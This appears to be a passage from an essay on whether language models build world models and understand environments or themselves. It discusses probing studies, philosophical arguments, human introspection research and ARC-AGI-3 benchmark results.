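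The two networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. The researchers could read the position with 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections for one and 17.1% for the other. Shortest routes rarely show what lies beyond a wrong turn, so the networks had little chance to learn it.

Othello shows the same contrast. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, a network trained on championship games produced a valid game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on random games. But in both cases the random training set was also far larger, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from variety. The training method may matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a same-state score of 0.71 for a Manhattan network that was also trained to predict its own next internal state.

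### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions also learns the law of gravity. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, which according to Newton is

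F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented these quantities should have needed few examples, but its forces were poor. The researchers also searched for a formula that fitted its output. They found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not depend on distance at all. When a simple predictor received the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

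But predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the format of the data had also caused problems. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from examples which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly.

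Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numbers and used linear probes to look for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse and the forces in the networks' activations. In a network given 100 earlier positions, the probes recovered the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less precisely (about 0.9). In a network given only the last two positions, they recovered the forces almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions made better predictions. The probe results don't show which quantities the networks used, because the activations weren't edited to test this. But they suggest that a network can model orbits well without learning Newton's law.

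### From small networks to large ones

Most of these networks are small by current standards, and each was trained on a huge number of examples from a single world. They show that a network trained only on sequences can form a representation of a state it never sees, and can use that representation. We can't infer from these results how complete such representations are in a general assistant.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. But these models were also trained on Othello. An assistant that simulates a particular shop has usually never seen that shop's records before and has to build up the state from the prompt.

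Two papers from 2026 have begun to examine this case. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports interventions on the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion weights, and concludes that structures the models form while reading a prompt contribute to their answers. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, the prompt lists fruits in the order a random walk visits them on a hidden network, and the model then has to use the network's links for a different task. Worked examples helped models use what they had represented, which suggests that large models also sometimes represent a state without using it.

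Tests of output alone are harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt described the forces only as "outcomes", so a model that knew Newton's law could still fail to recognise that it applied. Outsiders don't have access to the activations of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot probe or edit them.

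### What a partial model gets wrong

A simulator with a wrong rule should make the same mistake every time the rule applies, while one that has lost track of the current state should apply the right rules to the wrong state. Including the current state in the prompt should help with the second kind of error. Grok 4.6's wrong hidden number in the *GlobeBench* audit looks like that kind. The models in *EnvSimBench* were given the full state and still rejected valid wildlife sightings, so losing track of earlier events cannot explain that error.

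A partial model is also likely to confuse states that allow the same next step. In the Manhattan network, 91% of intersections had a representation closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. If the network confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move is still legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the whole board, the models' incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

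This kind of confusion could also explain why many responses in *EnvSimBench* are correct but come with wrong states, though nobody has examined those models' internals to check.

Errors should also be more common after histories that were rare in training, even if each step is simple. The SciWorld simulator trained only on a strong agent's episodes was unreliable when a weaker agent used it, and the networks trained on shortest routes similarly failed after a detour. Developers who want a robust simulator should therefore train it on clumsy and random actions as well as sensible ones.

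## Whether these failures show a lack of understanding

If a model gets a shop's stock wrong, we can conclude that it doesn't understand the shop, or that it understands nothing at all, only by assuming something further about what understanding requires. The two conclusions need different assumptions, and people who draw them rarely state the assumption they are making.

| Conclusion | Evidence | Premise it also needs |
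|---|---|---|
| The model does not understand itself | It describes itself wrongly | Anything that understands itself can describe itself correctly |
| The model does not understand the environment | It predicts the environment's responses wrongly | Anything that understands an environment can predict its responses correctly |
| The model understands nothing | Either failure | Anything that understands one subject also understands itself, or can predict environments |

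These failures are real, but each shows at most that the model does not understand the particular thing it got wrong. Models could not tell that they had been quantized, but some could name a habit they had just learned from examples. A simulator that could not predict search results was nearly perfect at simulating household tasks.

The conclusion that the model understands nothing is much stronger, because it requires ignorance of one subject to imply ignorance of every other. We don't conclude that a plumber knows nothing about pipes just because they misjudge their own temper.

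*LLMs aren't world models* (2025) is an unusually clear example of the broader argument because it treats failures to track an environment as a reason to expect failures of self-knowledge. Its author played weak, unusual chess moves against a chatbot, and at about the tenth move the chatbot tried to move a knight that wasn't there. From this and similar failures in image editing and programming, the author infers that language models learn models of the world only by accident. The author then argues that a system without a world model can have no notion of knowledge, truth or falsehood, so language models will never reliably know what they don't know.

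The essay also gives more weight to wrong answers than to right ones. One chatbot denied that image editors use a formula to blend a transparent layer with the one below. The author accepts that a better prompt would produce the correct explanation, but thinks this shows only that the model can put suitable words after the question. This is partly reasonable, since a model can memorise an explanation. But a model that answers correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another may have the knowledge and sometimes fail to use it.

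### What counts as understanding

One view is that understanding something means being able to reliably do things with it, such as answer new questions about it, spot mistakes and predict what will happen. Teachers judge students this way without examining their brains. Similarly, in 1982 the computer scientist Allen Newell defined knowledge as whatever we have to attribute to a system to explain its behaviour as a rational way of pursuing its goals, as described in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (Jacomy and Borra, 2024).

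If understanding is an ability, then a model's success or failure at predicting an environment is direct evidence of whether it understands that environment. But each result is evidence about only one ability, and a model's abilities are very uneven. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Communications of the ACM that people call this "jagged intelligence".

Others think that what happens inside the system matters too, because a program that has memorized the answer to every exam question could get the same mark as one that works the answers out. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that research on the internal workings of networks makes it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns. They add that such findings only bear on the question once we have a theory of understanding. Their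 own theory has several tiers, and they look for internal structures that unify many separate cases. The Othello network's representation of the board is a good example, because it works for any position, including positions that no legal game can reach.

Beckmann and Queloz also point out that networks use many different mechanisms side by side, unlike human thought. The philosopher Ben Levinstein similarly told Communications of the ACM that models form rough hypotheses about parts of the world and use them alongside shallower rules of thumb. If understanding depends on such internal models, we can conclude little from a wrong response until we know how the network produced it. The Manhattan network trained on random routes sometimes represented the taxi at the wrong intersection, but it had a nearly complete map, so it would be odd to conclude that it had learned nothing about the streets.

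#### Knowing what one knows

A more demanding view is that understanding includes knowing what you know. If a doctor is usually right about a disease but can't tell which diagnoses are guesses, we might hesitate to say the doctor understands it.

Jacomy and Borra tested models for both kinds of knowledge. They asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each person. The best model, GPT-4 as of July 2023, gave the right date 54.4% of the time. When all 32 wordings produced the same date, it was right 90.8% of the time.

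Philosophers traditionally say that knowledge requires a true belief held for good reason, and most add that the person must not be right by luck. For Jacomy and Borra, any statement a model asserts counts as a belief, and perfect consistency is enough to rule out luck. GPT-4 gave 24 February 1955 as Steve Jobs's birth date every time, so they conclude that it knew the date.

They argue that models nevertheless lack self-knowledge. ChatGPT gave several different birth dates for the singer Jon Micah Sumrall. When they asked whether it knew the date for certain, it sometimes said yes, sometimes said no, and most often suggested that it didn't know but gave a date anyway. They argue that training a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge would not solve this, because its statements about its knowledge are also outputs and will be as inconsistent as the rest.

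That doesn't follow, because a model could give a different date every time and still say each time that it was unsure. Some newer models' stated confidence has closely matched their accuracy on particular tasks. Consistency is also a doubtful test of knowledge. The small model Falcon-7B gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people but was right about only one of them. The test would count that date as something the model knew, though it may have been right by chance.

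Jacomy and Borra hold that a model can know a fact without knowing that it knows it. Even if they are right about self-knowledge, this view contradicts the claim that models understand nothing. Animals probably also know things without knowing that they know them. A dog that finds its way home seems to understand something about the route, but it may have no opinion about how well it knows the way.

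### Scepticism that does not depend on failures

Murray Shanahan's scepticism in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. A bare language model predicts which words come next, and Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. He accepts that a complete chatbot is at least the kind of system that could have beliefs, but argues that a simple one cannot use the words "true" and "false" as people do, because it doesn't inhabit the world that people share.

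If Shanahan is right, a model could pass every geography exam without knowing any geography, so exam results neither support nor weaken the argument. The argument is harder to apply to a system that acts, observes the result and corrects itself, because such a system has some of the contact with a world that a simple chatbot lacks.

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues do base their argument on failures. They distinguish mastering the rules and patterns of a language from using it in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, social skill and keeping track of a situation. The last of these is close to simulating an environment. In people, these four abilities depend partly on brain systems other than the one for language. The models of the time did well on the rules of language but failed many tests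 of its use. Because this position rests on test results, it has to change when they do.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) accept that people and models differ, but defend the possibility of AI cognition against arguments they consider too reductionist. They think these arguments rest partly on misconceptions about optimisation. Training rewards a network for predicting text, but this reward doesn't determine what the network computes to make its predictions, as the Othello network illustrates.

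### People who cannot explain themselves

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Most of them then solved the problem within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum and catching it as it swung back. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when Maier asked how they had thought of the solution.

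Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed this experiment and many others in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers judged clothing laid out in a row and chose the item on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. The shoppers said they chose based on the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also used a kind of baseline predictor when they studied how memorising certain words affected people's later answers. They asked outsiders to guess which words would have an effect. The guesses agreed closely with what the participants believed about themselves, but not with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what causes behaviour, which outsiders share. *Strangers to Themselves* found much the same for language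 models, which predicted their own habits no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

Maier's participants understood pendulums well enough to make one, although most could not say what had given them the idea. So a wrong account of how someone reached an answer doesn't show a lack of understanding. Claude wrongly claimed that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it got the right sum, so its mistake doesn't show that it fails to understand addition.

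People also follow rules they cannot state. English speakers end "cats" with a hiss and "dogs" with a buzz, and they apply the same pattern to invented words. Few could explain when to use each sound, but we would still say they know how to form a plural.

#### What people do know about themselves

People are much better at other kinds of self-report, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. We generally know what we are paying attention to, what we are feeling and what we plan to do better than an observer does. A shopper who is wrong about why they chose a nightgown still knows that they are shopping and whether they intend to buy it.

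A sceptic can therefore fall back on a weaker premise, that understanding requires some dependable self-knowledge but not a complete account of one's own thinking. The human examples don't refute this premise. Models meet the requirement only in some areas, and some of their correct answers about themselves, such as their names, come from information a developer supplied.

The weaker premise still needs a reason why self-knowledge should matter for understanding something else. There is a good reason in the case of confidence, because someone who can't tell their guesses from their knowledge won't know which beliefs to check when two of them conflict. It is much harder to see why a model should have to know how many bits its weights have to understand chemistry, since people can understand chemistry without being able to report how fast their neurons are firing.

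### Losing count and getting the rule wrong

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but most people lose track of it because it leaves too many clauses unfinished at once. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died.

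Simulating an environment likewise takes both knowledge of the rules and exact bookkeeping. Someone who knows what it means for two people to swap rooms will still lose track after 100 swaps if they have to do it in their head. The chatbot in the chess example had to play from a list of moves without seeing a board, which many people who know how to play could not do. Showing it the current position before each move would test its knowledge of the rules more fairly. If it still moved a knight that wasn't there, poor bookkeeping could not explain the mistake.

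*LLMs aren't world models* responds to comparisons with people by arguing that someone who does a task well in an interview but badly at work would improve if offered a million dollars, whereas companies have already spent billions on language models. This reply works for human failures caused by carelessness, but not for those caused by limited memory, since most people couldn't follow 1,000 swaps without writing anything down, whatever bonus they were offered.

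However, a defender could excuse any mistake by calling it a failure of performance. The excuse is convincing only if the defender can name the missing resource and supplying it removes most of the mistakes. This is true of Qwen3.8-27B on pairs of shuffles, where writing out its working removed nearly all its mistakes. Other failures don't fit the excuse. For example, the models that rejected valid wildlife sightings already had the program code, and reasoning barely helped on that benchmark. They seem to have applied a rule that did not exist.

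### Correct definitions and wrong examples

We excuse a person's slip more readily if they can explain the rule they broke. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we shouldn't automatically do the same for language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

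Their argument starts from how exams work. Let f(x) be 1 if a person or model treats x as a valid use of a concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct interpretation. There are many possible ways to get a concept wrong, but people use only a few of them. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S can therefore be enough to show that a person understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a keystone. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if

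f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

The model passes a test that only someone with the right concept should pass, but it has the concept wrong. This can happen if models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, in which case exams designed for people would not be valid tests of models.

The researchers used definitions as the keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about whether an example fit the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

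Models also contradicted themselves. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but it disagreed with this answer when asked to grade it separately. In a systematic test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged what it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03, so even then not all language models had this kind of inconsistency.

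The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with people, because the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes, but many students can define a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. The researchers themselves note that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before deciding the student understands it.

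They therefore repeated the analysis with keystones that also required several correct judgements of examples. This helped only modestly, but a model had to get ten further questions right to count as understanding a concept. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between defining a concept and applying it still matters, particularly for simulation. A model may correctly explain that shipping an order reduces the stock and then leave the stock unchanged. The correct explanation isn't enough to show that the error was only a slip, but the model may still understand something about stock. Similarly, getting 28% of examples wrong is different from guessing.

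### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A memorised definition doesn't help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without words or instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, introduced it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player has to discover by trial and error what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first.

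Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that everyone solved every game.

A model loses points for wasted moves. If it finishes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for that level is

(h / a)²,

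so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Models can get slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the opening one is worth only 1/15 of the total.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people did, would have scored 6.7%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still below 1%. In the spring of 2026, these scores were strong evidence that language models could not work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

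Scores rose sharply over the following months. They also depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning a model could use after each move.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize kept this setup deliberately simple to make models' shortcomings more visible and comparisons fairer. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, accepted such settings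 as fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for this benchmark.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2. Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that this score depended on the adapted setup. The 70.3% figure comes from ARC Prize's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

#### One model, two scores

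The gap between the setups looks like one between competence and performance, because the weights were the same and supplying a missing resource removed nearly all the failures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level on the adapted setup, but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard one. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped much more than increasing its reasoning effort at each move.

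The lower score may still reveal a real weakness. ARC Prize points out that the standard setup provides all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. It expects a future general intelligence to succeed under these conditions. To take good notes, a model must anticipate what it will need once the rest of its reasoning is gone. This depends partly on self-knowledge, so a model could understand the game and still lose because it misjudged what it would forget.

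At the maximum reasoning effort on the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. It recorded the rules and the positions of objects in its notes, using its own compact code. One plan specified which mechanisms to extend and shorten, by how much and in what order.

In a separate setup where it could also run programs, it wrote a maze solver for a game with moving guards, then added code for fighting and for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools, so comparing its results with theirs wouldn't be fair. But the setup let it correct itself in a way that a chatbot producing only text can't.

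#### What these scores change

ARC-AGI-3 refutes the general claim that language models cannot learn how an unfamiliar environment works. *LLMs aren't world models* predicted that a breakthrough would one day give machines a general ability to model "novel worlds", but held that language models on their own were the wrong approach. It also acknowledged that someone could protect this view by saying that whatever learns a world model is not a true language model, a defence that would make the claim impossible to disprove.

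The scores also do not show that all language models have this ability. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%, according to ARC Prize. Anyone arguing about what language models understand therefore has to specify which model they mean.

Some of the improvement could also come from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of this with the earlier ARC tests, in which numbers stand for colours. Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number although the prompt didn't explain the code or mention the test. A developer could generate thousands of games in the format of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. This would make the format familiar, but the model would still have to discover the rules of the games used for scoring, which are private and deliberately differ from the public ones.

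Learning the rules is also different from simulating an environment exactly. GPT-6 Astra got only about half of the responses right on *GlobeBench*, where it saw only the history. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees the new position after every move and can correct a mistaken prediction before relying on it again. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not consider Astra a general intelligence.

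A model can learn an environment's rules, use them efficiently and still fail to reproduce a long sequence of the environment's responses. The failure on *GlobeBench* is therefore evidence against exact simulation, but not against every kind of understanding of environments. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model understands itself, because it doesn't require the model to describe itself or explain its choices.

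### Fluency does not prove understanding either

A correct description or simulation can be as misleading as a wrong one, because it can lead readers to credit the model with more understanding than the test supports. A model can repeat a description of its architecture from its training text, and a simulator can write the right response while getting the environment's state wrong.

Some philosophers think that even perfect output would not show understanding. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers could be perfect without the person understanding any of them. Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and argued that simulating understanding doesn't produce it either. One well-known reply is that the whole room, including the rule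 book, might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. Higher benchmark scores cannot resolve this dispute because it is about what understanding is.

If understanding means reliable ability, Astra's success in new games is strong evidence that it understands them. We also need to know how it succeeded if understanding requires a usable internal model. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) makes this point about people, noting that ARC-AGI-3 scores don't capture most of a player's thinking, so the researchers had people think aloud while they played.

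Astra's notes are the closest equivalent, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. An experimenter could test the notes on the standard setup by changing one rule in them, such as which way a key moves an object, before Astra's next turn. If Astra then planned its moves by the altered rule, the notes would be guiding its play. The next position would contradict the rule, and a player that understood the game should correct the note.
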